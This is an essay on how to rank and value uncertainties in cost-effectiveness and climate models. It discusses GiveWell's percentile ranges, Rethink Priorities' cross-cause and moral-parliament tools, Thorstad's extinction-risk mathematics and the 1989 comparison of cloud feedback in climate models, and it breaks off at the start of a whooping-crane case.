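GiveWell answered its critics in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. One critic, Noah Haber, had argued that a funder who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by luck, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Haber recommended fully simulating each programme and basing the decision on a low point of the results, such as the 20th percentile.

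GiveWell accepted part of this. It committed to routinely giving 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and to running simple simulations for some programmes, including its top charities. One reason for the simulations was that they could help identify the inputs where more desk research would be useful. In its illustration, the estimate for bednets in Uganda was 18x, with a range from 7x to 27x.

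GiveWell declined to go further for several reasons. Specifying a distribution for every input would take a long time and would still be subjective, since some inputs, such as the chance that another funder would step in, have no statistical interval. Moving the models from spreadsheets to statistical software would make them harder for outsiders to check. GiveWell also thought that deciding on the 20th percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it already discounts weak evidence input by input. For instance, it cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%. Finally, a simulation captures only the uncertainty in inputs that are already in the model.

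The reply describes two errors that percentiles can easily miss, both found by checking whether individual numbers made sense. GiveWell had marked down bednets by 59% for insecticide resistance in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, because it had averaged very noisy tests country by country. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of child deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in one Nigerian state, although a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

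*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* takes the other side. It argues that staff intuitions about where to spend research time are roughly reliable but could be better, and that GiveWell should calculate the value of information before it funds a trial or assigns its researchers. It considers modelling only part of the uncertainty a poor compromise. The case is strongest for expensive trials. For desk research, the calculation could easily take more work than it saves.

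In its latest statement, GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough". It uses them mainly to judge whether a programme clears a minimum bar, which has been 6x since May 2026, and not to rank the programmes above it. GiveWell used to define 1x by the cash programme of GiveDirectly, but new research led it to raise its estimate for that programme three- to fourfold. It now defines 1x by the cost of doubling consumption for someone at the poverty line, which kept the old scale almost unchanged. None of the percentile ranges for the malaria medicine reflected the uncertainty about this benchmark.

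GiveWell also checks some grants after making them. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff discuss a grant that turned out about twice as cost-effective as they had expected, and the researcher Alex Cohen calls the estimates made at the time of a grant "pretty noisy".

Max Ghenis's *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost effectiveness* (2026) describes a web tool that rebuilds GiveWell's models of six charities and lets anyone change the inputs. The tool reproduces GiveWell's November 2025 results almost exactly for five of them. Doubling the value of a young child's life doubles the cost-effectiveness figure for all four charities that mainly save lives, and the order stays the same. Doubling the cost per child of bednets in the Democratic Republic of Congo halves their figure, from 14.6x to 7.3x. In these models, practical facts change the order more readily than values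 do, because the values affect most of the charities alike.

The tool varies one input at a time, as Ghenis acknowledges. A reader who had worked in northern Nigeria pointed out that when outreach improved there, coverage rose, fewer children dropped out and supplies became steadier at the same time. Health economists have standard methods for correlated inputs, but these require an estimate of how strong the correlation is, which varies from place to place.

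### A funding bar in place of zero

GiveWell's decision has the same form as the choice between acting and not acting, except that the alternative is to spend the money on something else that just meets its funding bar. Suppose only the death rate in Burkina Faso is uncertain, and the programme's cost-effectiveness follows a skewed (log-normal) distribution with an average of 18x and roughly the spread that GiveWell gives it. The table shows what learning the death rate would be worth before deciding whether to fund the programme.

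| Bar | Chance that the programme falls below the bar | Value of learning the death rate, as a share of the grant's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 38% | 8% |
| 6x | 18% | 2% |

For nematodes, on Grilo's figures, knowing whether their lives are good was worth 0.91 and acting on the best guess only 0.67, so the corresponding share was about 136%. GiveWell, by contrast, can fund the programme now and do its research alongside, with little at risk if the ranking of inputs is wrong. The research may still be worth paying for. On a grant of $10 million with the bar at 10x, learning the death rate would do as much good as another $1.5 million spent at the bar. Lowering the bar to 6x cuts that to about $0.6 million, even with the same facts about malaria.

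### Effects the model leaves out

The sign is known only for the effect on people. *PSA for vegan donors* reports that GiveWell's moral weights do not include nonhuman animals. People who survive childhood go on to eat meat and eggs, so counting farmed animals would reduce the benefit of saving lives and might reverse it. Among the countries where GiveWell's top charities work, rough estimates that count only poultry put the reduction between 0.03% in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 9.7% in South Sudan. Counting other farmed animals would increase the reduction, and so would a spread of factory farming.

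Grilo argued in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* that saving lives in countries such as Nigeria could cause very large harm to farmed animals in the near term. He was not confident that saving lives there is harmful overall, partly because chickens might come to have good lives in some countries over the next few decades. Counting soil animals could also make the overall effect positive again, since by his 2025 figures the extra farmland helped them far more than it helped or harmed anyone else.

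*Should GiveWell offer Animal Welfare regrants on an opt-in basis?* quotes GiveWell as saying that it does not recommend animal charities because it has limited research capacity and two other organisations already study the question. That reason does not apply to the animals that its own health grants affect. A reader of the vegan donor's post offered a better defence, that donors disagree widely about animals, so building one view into the models would make them less useful to donors who hold another.

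In the same discussion, Grilo suggested that GiveWell could start by estimating how much cropland and pasture each of its programmes adds per dollar. These estimates would show which grants depend most on whether the animals' lives are good or bad, though they would not settle that question.

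## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model and the long-term future

GiveWell compares health programmes with one another. A donor who is also considering animal charities or projects to prevent human extinction needs a common scale. In 2023, Rethink Priorities published a software tool for this purpose, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model. It expresses results as the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) that $1,000 would avert.

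Rethink Priorities warned that its tool was inadequate for definitive comparisons. It recommended the tool mainly for seeing how the choice of inputs affects the results, so it hoped to learn about uncertainties from a model it did not trust to rank the projects.

### How the model works

For health charities, the model starts from existing estimates such as GiveWell's and puts a probability distribution around each one. For animal charities, it uses the number of farmed animals, the share a campaign reaches, how much it improves their lives, and its cost. It then scales the result by the animals' probability of sentience and their welfare ranges.

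The model assumes that a project changes the yearly risk of extinction for only a few decades. The project's value is the number of extra years of human life that result. By default, the model counts only the next thousand years, when the Earth's capacity limits the population. Users can extend the period, in which case the model assumes that humans spread to other star systems at a constant speed in every direction.

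The software runs 150,000 simulations, each with random inputs and a random draw for whether the project succeeds. The project gets its full value in some runs and no value, or a negative one, in others, whereas a simpler model would account for a 30% chance of failure by cutting every result by 30%. In most runs, a project to prevent extinction makes no difference, because humanity survives without it or dies out despite it. In a few runs it saves humanity, and in a few it backfires and causes extinction. The default settings give projects on AI risk a nontrivial chance of backfiring.

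### An average that keeps changing sign

If the user allows for a long future, the model's average result swings between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 runs to the next. Suppose a project prevents extinction in 6 runs out of every 100,000 and causes it in 4. A batch will contain 9 rescues and 6 disasters on average, but roughly one batch in five will contain more disasters than rescues by chance. The real model is noisier, because a single run with an enormous future can outweigh all the others.

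These swings are sampling error. Rethink Priorities found that the average settles down after billions of runs. But whether it settles above or below zero depends on what the user assumed about backfiring. The made-up project comes out as good because 6 is more than 4, and nobody has data that would determine either number for a real project.

The model also draws each input independently, and a connection it leaves out could reverse the sign of the expected value. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a link between the chance of backfiring and how fast humanity could later settle space. Even a very weak link could be enough. Suppose the future is equally likely to be small, worth 1 unit, or vast, worth 1,000. In the small case the made-up project causes 7.1 rescues and 2.9 disasters per 100,000 runs, and in the vast case 4.9 rescues and 5.1 disasters. The averages are still 6 and 4, but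 the expected value is now negative, because the slight excess of disasters occurs when the future is worth a thousand times more. Studying the inputs one at a time would not reveal this.

### The two inputs that matter most

In the long-future version, the value of preventing extinction depends mostly on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they expand, and very little on the value of an individual life.

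This follows from geometry. If people settle a sphere that grows at speed $s$ for a time $T$, at a constant population density, the total years of life are proportional to $s^3T^4$. Doubling the speed multiplies the total by 8 and doubling the time multiplies it by 16, while doubling the value of each year of life only doubles the total value. Speed and time are also among the least known inputs. Rethink Priorities admits that we have no idea how feasible it will be to settle other star systems. Yet including a high speed as a possibility makes the expected value extremely high, almost regardless of how unlikely that speed is.

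Rethink Priorities concluded from this that research to clarify the extreme values of inputs may be "particularly important and neglected". Even for less speculative projects, results too rare to fit on its charts accounted for much of the expected value. The conclusion is reasonable, but the ranking again depends on where the user ends each range. The tool also cannot estimate the value of studying the two leading inputs, because its separate part for valuing research covers only health and animal welfare.

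### Thorstad's simple model

A much simpler model, by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes it easier to see why the time until extinction matters so much. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked through its consequences. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value $v$, that the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century, and that nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

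$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a project removes a share $f$ of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for all that follows, which comes to $v/r$. So the project is worth

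$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk cancels out of the project's value. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth $5v$, so the project is worth $0.1v$. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth of it adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth $50v$, so the project is still worth $0.1v$.

In this model, a high risk of extinction does not make it more urgent to reduce the risk, though many people assume it does. The level of risk makes no difference if the project removes a share of it, and a high risk makes the project less valuable if the project removes a fixed number of percentage points, since the value is then $fv/r$. Thorstad found the same tension between high risk and the value of reducing it when he let each century be worth more than the last. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this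 century's risk is worth about $50,000v$ at a risk of 0.2% per century, but only $4.5v$ at 20%.

### The time of perils

The result changes if risk is high now and will soon be low for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Let the risk be $r$ for the first $N$ centuries and $r_l$ in every later one. The project is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

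The first term is the project's effect within the dangerous period, which cannot exceed $fv$. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. The table gives the total when the current risk is 20% per century and the project removes a tenth of this century's risk.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
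| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The same project can be worth 160 centuries or a tenth of one. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, spending heavily to survive it makes sense, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

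The later risk has to be very low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's work, sets out the arithmetic behind his point. Even with a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.0045%.

In this model, the current risk matters much less than the later risk. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, raising the current risk from 10% to 50% raises the project's value from $90v$ to $250v$. Raising the later risk from 0.01% to 1% cuts the value from $160v$ to $1.6v$. But the forecasts Thorstad cites, such as Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe, all cover the period up to 2100. Someone who used this model to direct research would give low priority to estimating the risk in that period.

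### The sign and the growth of value

Every entry in the table is a multiple of $v$, which Thorstad assumes is positive. But if the suffering in an average century outweighs the happiness, perhaps because of farmed or wild animals, preventing extinction does harm, and it does the most harm where the table gives the largest numbers. If the project may backfire, $f$ can be negative too. The project's value then depends on the product of two uncertain signs, as in the earlier A × B example, so learning only one of them may be worth nothing.

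Muñoz Morán extended the model for Rethink Priorities in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. He combined four possible paths for extinction risk with five for the growth of value, and calculated the value of a project that removes a ten-thousandth of that risk for five years. The project's value ranged from 0.0005 to about 55,000 years of a world like today's, a factor of about 110 million.

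The two paths interact strongly. If value stays constant, replacing a constant risk with a time of perils makes the project 18 times as valuable. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settle space, the same replacement makes it about 160,000 times as valuable. Making the project's effect last 500 years instead of 5 matters much less, multiplying its value by about 23 in a time of perils. These comparisons clearly rank the inputs he included. But he left paths with negative value to future work, so the ranking doesn't include uncertainty about the sign of $v$.

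### Can anyone research these inputs?

A hypothetical example can show how much knowing the answers would be worth to a funder. Suppose a century is worth +1 with probability 70% and −1 with probability 30%. There is a 10% chance of a time of perils, in which case the project is worth 160 times the value of a century. Otherwise the risk stays at 20% forever, and the project is worth a tenth of the value of a century. The funder could instead spend the money on something certain to be worth 1.

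The project has an expected value of 6.4, so the funder chooses it. Learning whether centuries are good or bad would be worth 5.1, and learning whether there is a time of perils would be worth 0.9. At a 1% chance of a time of perils, the order reverses. Learning whether centuries are good or bad would then be worth 0.5, and learning whether there is a time of perils would be worth 0.6.

These values assume a complete answer, and it is hard to imagine a study that would give one. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction five centuries from now, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to manage its technology, for instance by becoming more united. *High risk, low reward* replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people. Uniting the world would therefore multiply the population under each of their governments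 by at most twenty, far too small a change to produce the fall in risk that the hypothesis needs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model is a better argument for a time of perils. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that spends optimally moves towards safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the view, but doubts two of its assumptions. First, Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Second, societies may not spend optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because answering it would take too much space.

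An exchange like this might move a careful reader's probability of a time of perils from 10% to 5% or 15%. Neither change would affect the made-up funder's decision, because the project remains the better choice until the probability falls below about 1.5%. A study that moved the probability of good centuries from 70% to 60% or 80% wouldn't affect the decision either, because the threshold is about 53%. A ranking by the value of complete knowledge puts these two questions at the top, even though feasible studies of them may be worthless to this funder.

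One reply is that the questions look hopeless partly because so few people work on them. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of effective altruists' priority-setting effort in 2025 went to comparing specific projects across causes. Some of the neglected inputs also look easier to study than the main two. Researchers could study how long the effects of past safety laws or treaties lasted, or whether a given sum of money removes a fixed share of a risk or a fixed amount. These inputs matter less in the model, but a modest study could plausibly change someone's mind about them.

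### The rule for combining moral theories

Some of the most important uncertainties are moral. People disagree about how much animals count, whether creating happy people is good, and how much risk to accept for a large benefit. A donor can give some weight to several moral theories, but then needs a rule for turning them into one decision. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities argues that this rule may matter more than the theories.

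Davis (2025), in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, used a *Moral Parliament Tool* in which delegates representing different theories decide how to spend a budget. He gave every theory the same weight and offered three projects from each of three causes: global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. Depending on the decision rule, any one of the three causes could receive at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it. Adding a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest control practices, changed the results substantially when delegates voted by awarding points to projects by rank.

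A 2026 example shows why an ordinary sensitivity analysis can miss this. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a newer model that replaced the 2023 tool's single answer with allocations for different moral and empirical views. One view is neutral about risk. Another discounts the best outcomes, giving less and less weight to those above the 97.5th percentile and none to those above the 99.9th.

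| Fund | Score on the neutral view | Score on the sceptical view |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Removing the best few percent of outcomes changes the biosecurity fund's score from extremely good to harmful but lowers GiveWell's by about 1%. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says the exact threshold is a judgement call.

Suppose a donor gives the neutral view a 20% probability and the sceptical view 80%. One rule is to divide the money in those proportions and spend each share as that view recommends. Another is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which the philosopher Tarsney treats as the standard example in this literature. With this rule, the donor scores each option under every theory, weights the scores by the theories' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. The walkthrough gives the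 results in the 20% row below, and the other rows follow from its scores.

| Weight on the neutral view | Each view spends its own share | Highest expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% GiveWell, 3% biosecurity | 100% GiveWell |
| 10% | 90% GiveWell, 10% biosecurity | 100% biosecurity |
| 20% | 80% GiveWell, 20% biosecurity | 100% biosecurity |
| 30% | 70% GiveWell, 30% biosecurity | 100% biosecurity |

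At a weight of 20%, changing the rule moves 80% of the money. An analyst who used the second rule and varied the weight between 10% and 30% would miss this. They would find that the weight has no effect and conclude that the donor's moral uncertainty does not matter. The choice of rule is a structural uncertainty, so varying the inputs does not test it.

An analyst can still run the model under several rules and compare the results, as Davis did. Estimating the value of knowing the right rule is much harder, because the formula for the value of resolving an input averages over the possible answers. To average over moral theories, the analyst must put their scores on a common scale and weight them by probability, which already means adopting expected choiceworthiness.

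Davis also doubts that research will settle the matter soon. Philosophers have studied these rules in depth only since about 2000, and their arguments mostly show that each view has some unattractive consequence. He considers such arguments weaker evidence than a single randomized trial, and people who compare charities usually want even a trial repeated before they trust it.

### Replies to Davis

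Davis argues that expected choiceworthiness does not specify enough for someone to accept it and carry on. Suppose a donor gives 10% credence to a moral theory and 0.1% to a version with the same principles but stakes 100,000 times as high. The second version then counts a thousand times as much as the first, and such versions are hard to rule out completely.

Another response is to treat the rule as one more uncertain input. The current model weights six rules and averages the resulting allocations. This stops any one rule from deciding the allocation alone, but averaging is itself a rule, and the weights are further judgements. Rethink Priorities says that reasonable changes to several inputs can meaningfully shift the allocation, and it is still working on a fuller sensitivity analysis. The model already directs donations through a fund that opened in May 2026 and has since made its first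 distribution.

In reply to a reader's question, Rethink Priorities agreed that its results can depend on whether the period beyond 500 years gets a weight of zero or any other number. The walkthrough uses a weight of 0.1, but on the neutral view anything above about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ would let the far future outweigh GiveWell's whole score. Varying the weight from 0.05 to 0.2 would therefore make the weight look unimportant. Rethink Priorities also told the reader that some of the 14 views behind its own allocation ignore the far future entirely, which limits the effect. It defends explicit models by arguing that people who decide without one rely on the same assumptions and cannot examine them.

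Davis thinks that under any rule, donors can still reject some options, such as a charity that does the same thing as another at a higher cost. He takes the uncertainty as a reason to spread money across causes, though he does not argue for this at length.

A reader named Lukas objected that people need not remain uncertain about every contested moral question. He thinks there are no moral facts of the kind science discovers, and that forming firm convictions about one's values can be as sensible as choosing a career. Davis replied that people with different convictions would still have to bargain, so they would still face the choice of rule in another form.

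Grilo said he gives a weight of 100% to total hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only the sum of pleasure and suffering matters. Nick, another reader, asked whether Grilo was completely sure, since even a little belief in another theory might lead him to disregard nematodes. Grilo kept to 100%, which leaves him with no other theories to combine with it. He added that he was still more uncertain than Davis about some priorities because of doubts about the facts.

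## Clouds in climate models

Nobody knows yet whether nematodes suffer or how long humanity will last, so we can't check whether Grilo and Rethink Priorities ranked their uncertainties well. Climate science offers an older case where more of the answers are known. In 1989, Robert Cess and colleagues compared 14 climate models whose forecasts differed widely and traced most of the differences to clouds. Scientists did not know then whether changes in clouds would amplify or dampen global warming.

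A climate *feedback* is an effect of warming that amplifies or dampens the warming. Feedbacks that amplify it are called positive and those that dampen it negative, so "positive" does not mean good here. *Cloud feedback* is the part of the total feedback that comes from changes in clouds.

### How clouds can push in either direction

*Processes and Modelling* (Cubasch and Cess, 1990), a chapter of the first report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, explains how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the Earth. The doubling cuts the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre, and the Earth warms until it again emits as much as it absorbs. Each degree of warming adds 3.3 watts per square metre to what it emits, so with no feedbacks it would warm by 1.2°C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse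 gas, and this raises the figure to 1.9°C.

Clouds are harder to work out because they have two large and opposite effects. They trap about 31 watts of outgoing heat and keep out about 44 watts of sunlight, for a net cooling of about 13 watts. Cloud feedback is the change in that balance as the Earth warms. If the net cooling fell from 13 watts to 11, that 2-watt loss of cooling would add to the original 4 watts and amplify the warming.

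The balance could shift for several reasons. A smaller area of cloud lets in more sunlight but also lets out more heat. Clouds that rise to colder altitudes emit less heat to space, which amplifies warming. Clouds that hold more water may reflect more sunlight, which dampens warming, although in one model Cess studied, other cloud changes cancelled this effect. Cubasch and Cess concluded that nobody could determine the sign of the net effect in advance.

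### The comparison of 14 models

Before 1989, researchers had estimated cloud feedback with only two of the large three-dimensional models. Clouds multiplied the warming by 1.3 in one and by 1.8 in the other. From those two results alone, the sign of the feedback would have seemed settled and its size roughly known.

Manowitz (1990), in *Global Climate Feedbacks*, reprinted the article in which Cess and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 models. The obvious test was to double the carbon dioxide in each model and see how much it warmed. But this took a great deal of computer time, and part of the difference in the results came from differences in the models' present-day climates. The researchers therefore ran the problem backwards. Each group simulated a world with the sea surface 2 degrees colder than today and another with it 2 degrees warmer, then recorded how much more energy the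 warmer Earth lost to space. This extra loss, $G$, is the heating that would be needed to sustain the warming $\Delta T$. The sensitivity of the model is

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta T}{G}$$

so a model is very sensitive if a little heating sustains a lot of warming. To exclude the effects of snow and ice, the simulations took place in a permanent July with fixed sea ice.

The groups also averaged the energy flows over clear skies alone, which gave a second sensitivity, $\lambda_c$, from the same simulation. The two are related by

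$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_c} = 1 + \frac{\Delta C}{G}$$

where $\Delta C$ is the change in the net effect of clouds on the Earth's energy balance. A ratio above 1 means that clouds amplify warming. These are six of the 14 results, in degrees per watt per square metre:

| Model | Sensitivity | Sensitivity under clear skies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
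| Canadian Climate Centre | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| UK Meteorological Office | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Laboratoire de Météorologie Dynamique, France | 0.90 | 0.42 | 2.14 |
| ECMWF, University of Hamburg version | 1.11 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| US National Center for Atmospheric Research, version 0 | 1.11 | 0.45 | 2.47 |

The sensitivities varied nearly threefold with clouds included, while the clear-sky figures clustered around 0.47. Excluding clouds reduced the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.04, which removed about 97% of the variance. For 4 watts of heating, the sensitivities correspond to warming of 1.6°C to 4.4°C with clouds and 1.7°C to 2.3°C without them. Clouds amplified the warming in eleven models and dampened it in the other three, one of them only barely.

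*Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes in 19 atmospheric general circulation models* (1990), a later and larger comparison, found the same roughly threefold variation and the same main cause. It also stressed that cloud feedback results from all the interacting processes in a model. The ranking therefore identified an area for research but not which equation to fix.

Models can predict similar total warming even when they disagree about the effect of clouds. Cubasch and Cess described two models that warmed by 4.0°C and 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled. Clouds multiplied the warming by about 1.2 in one model and 1.6 in the other, but a difference in the effect of snow and ice happened to cancel most of the gap.

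### What happened to the sign

By 1989 clouds were already the main suspected cause of disagreement among climate models, as Cess and colleagues said in their introduction. They showed how much of the disagreement clouds explained, and that the sign of the cloud feedback varied between models. The US Department of Energy, which supported the comparison, was also planning a programme of ground and aircraft measurements of clouds and radiation at about that time. In *Comparison of the seasonal change in cloud-radiative forcing from atmospheric general circulation models*, Cess, Zhang and colleagues (1997) continued the work, using satellite data to check how well simulated clouds followed the observed ones through the seasons.

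Progress was slow. In *How Do Clouds Affect Climate and Climate Change?*, part of its 2013 report, the IPCC still judged it only "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) that clouds amplify warming. In the 2021 report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimated the net cloud feedback at +0.42 watts per square metre per degree, with a very likely range from −0.10 to +0.94, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*. They had high confidence that the feedback is positive and judged a negative one very unlikely. The range is consistent with that judgement, since the probability of a negative value is about 9% if the range covers 90% of a normal distribution.

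The uncertainty range had halved since the previous report. Much of the reduction came from low clouds over the subtropical oceans, which had been the largest source of uncertainty. Researchers combined climate models, satellite observations and simulations detailed enough to represent the clouds explicitly, and found strong evidence that these clouds amplify warming.

The newest studies support the IPCC's conclusion that the cloud feedback is positive, but they differ on its size. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, estimated the feedback from observed links between clouds and the surrounding weather conditions. They found it robustly positive, and all three of their methods suggested that the climate is somewhat more sensitive to carbon dioxide than models alone indicate. But *Recent cloud trends and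 extremes reaffirm moderate climate sensitivity* supports a moderate sensitivity. Low clouds have been reflecting less sunlight in recent years, which had led to speculation that the feedback was larger than expected. Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, explained the decline by known processes and found similar trends in climate models.

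The ranking has held up in the sense that matters most for research. Clouds were the largest source of disagreement in 1989, and Forster and colleagues still listed them as the largest contributor to uncertainty about feedbacks in 2021. But the top-ranked uncertainty can be slow to resolve. More than thirty years of work has settled the sign of the cloud feedback fairly well but left its size in dispute.

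### Why the inference worked

The spread in the 14 models' results came from groups who had each tried to build a realistic atmosphere. No single person chose that spread, whereas Grilo chose the one for nematode welfare himself. Some of the models had common ancestors, and by the article's description the 14 came from about nine lineages. But related models could still differ greatly. The two versions of the European model had sensitivities of 0.40 and 1.11, although the researchers listed only a revised radiation code and a change of horizontal resolution between them.

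The models also shared well-understood physics for everything except clouds. Their clear-sky figures agreed closely, so the researchers could trace the models' disagreement to clouds. If the clear-sky figures had been scattered too, the comparison would have shown only that climate models were unreliable.

Models could agree because they all make the same mistake, so an outside check is important. Satellites could provide one because they measure the energy leaving the Earth separately for clear and cloudy skies. Cubasch and Cess used satellite measurements of how much more heat water vapour traps over warmer seas to calculate a clear-sky sensitivity of 0.48, close to the models' average of 0.47. The check was not fully independent, because models supplied the small part of the 0.48 that accounts for sunlight absorbed by water vapour. Satellites could also measure the present effect of clouds,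 so funders had a clear way to start on the question that ranked first in the comparison. There is no similar way to measure the welfare of a mite or the risk of extinction in five centuries.

### What the comparison missed

The 1989 test warmed the whole sea surface by the same amount. Real warming is uneven, and researchers have since found that its pattern strongly affects clouds. The pattern of sea temperatures changes how stable the lowest few kilometres of air are, which changes how much low cloud forms. Climate scientists call this the *pattern effect*. Cloud feedback therefore differs between the warming observed so far and the warming projected for the future, according to *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, a plan by Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues for the next round of model comparisons.

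The effect is large. In *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026) estimated that in the mid-1990s the Earth lost about 3 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, and that this figure has since fallen to about 2. If the feedback stayed constant, 1.3°C of warming would balance 4 watts per square metre of heating at the first value, and 2°C would at the second. The estimate depends partly on models, because the team trained a neural network on climate simulations and then applied it to observed temperatures. Forster and colleagues credit the discovery of the effect with helping to reconcile previously conflicting estimates of the climate's sensitivity.

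Cess and colleagues did caution that uniform warming left out changes in the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles, which might produce a cloud feedback of their own. But the test could not show how much this might matter, because every model received the same uniform warming. It also could not detect the quick response of clouds to carbon dioxide itself, before the surface warms, because the researchers never changed the carbon dioxide. Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues think that such responses to greenhouse gases may have contributed about as much to recent cloud trends as the decline in air pollution has.

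The models left out other processes entirely. According to Cubasch and Cess, as of 1990 nobody had joined a model of the carbon cycle to a full model of the atmosphere and ocean, so a comparison of atmospheric models could not show how much carbon the land and sea would absorb or release as they warmed. The researchers who compared the models also suppressed the effect of snow, but this is a smaller fault because they did it deliberately and later studied the effect separately in *Interpretation of snow-climate feedback as produced by 17 general circulation models* (Cess, Potter and colleagues).

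An error that all the models share is harder to find. Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues report that parts of the recent pattern of ocean warming, such as the contrast between the eastern and western tropical Pacific, fall outside the range of all the simulations. They do not yet know whether the models get natural variation wrong, the response to greenhouse gases, or both. Finding this mismatch required observations, because comparing the models with each other could not have revealed it.

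### How much one success proves

The case fits only part of the question about models that cannot tell good from bad. The sign of cloud feedback was uncertain, but all 14 models had a positive sensitivity, which means that extra heating, such as more carbon dioxide would cause, warms the planet. Clouds removed at most 30% of that warming. The uncertainty about clouds therefore changed the size of a harm that everyone in the comparison already expected, whereas for Grilo the uncertain component could reverse the conclusion about whether an action helps or harms.

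The researchers were also ranking uncertainties about a physical quantity without linking them to a decision. Estimating the answer's value to a government would also require an economic model of climate damage. The ranking can also change with governments' choices. Forster and colleagues found that the climate's sensitivity is the main source of uncertainty in temperature forecasts for this century if emissions are moderate to high, while aerosols and other short-lived pollutants also contribute substantially if emissions fall to net zero.

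The cloud feedback example is also subject to *hindsight selection*. People cite it because the ranking turned out well, and they would be much less likely to cite a comparison of models that led researchers to study something unimportant. This selection can make a success almost useless as evidence.

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a case was picked at random or because it succeeded. Suppose we think it equally likely that ranking uncertainties by the disagreement between models is a good method, which finds the right priority 80% of the time, or a poor one, which finds it 20% of the time. If we pick one case at random and it is a success, the probability that the method is good rises from 50% to 80%. If someone instead searches ten independent cases for a success and reports one, the probability rises only to about 53%, because a good method would almost certainly succeed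 at least once in ten cases, and a poor one would do so 89% of the time.

A fairer test would start from a list written before the answers were known. For example, one could take every process that comparisons of climate models singled out in 1990 and check how many proved important, how many did not, and which important ones were missing. Clouds would count as a success and the pattern effect as an omission. Two cases are far too few to give a success rate, and both come from a field with good physics and satellite data to check its results.

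## Choosing what to learn about whooping cranes

The climate modellers had well-understood physics and satellites to check their results against. In 2009, crane biologists in Wisconsin ranked their uncertainties using little more than their own judgement, and within a few years field biologists had tested the hypothesis ranked first.

Whooping cranes are large, endangered wading birds, and in 2008 fewer than 400 lived in the wild. Since 2001, conservation groups have released captive-bred young cranes in Wisconsin to found a new migratory flock. The adults survived well, formed pairs and laid eggs, but then usually abandoned their nests. By the end of spring 2009, the flock had laid eggs in 41 nests. Chicks hatched in three of them, and only one chick lived long enough to fly. Managers at Necedah National Wildlife Refuge, the flock's main nesting area, had several explanations for the abandoned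 nests, which called for different remedies.

Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011) used the problem in *Which uncertainty* to show how the value of information can guide research. They facilitated the workshop, and the refuge manager took part as the decision maker.

### How they asked the experts

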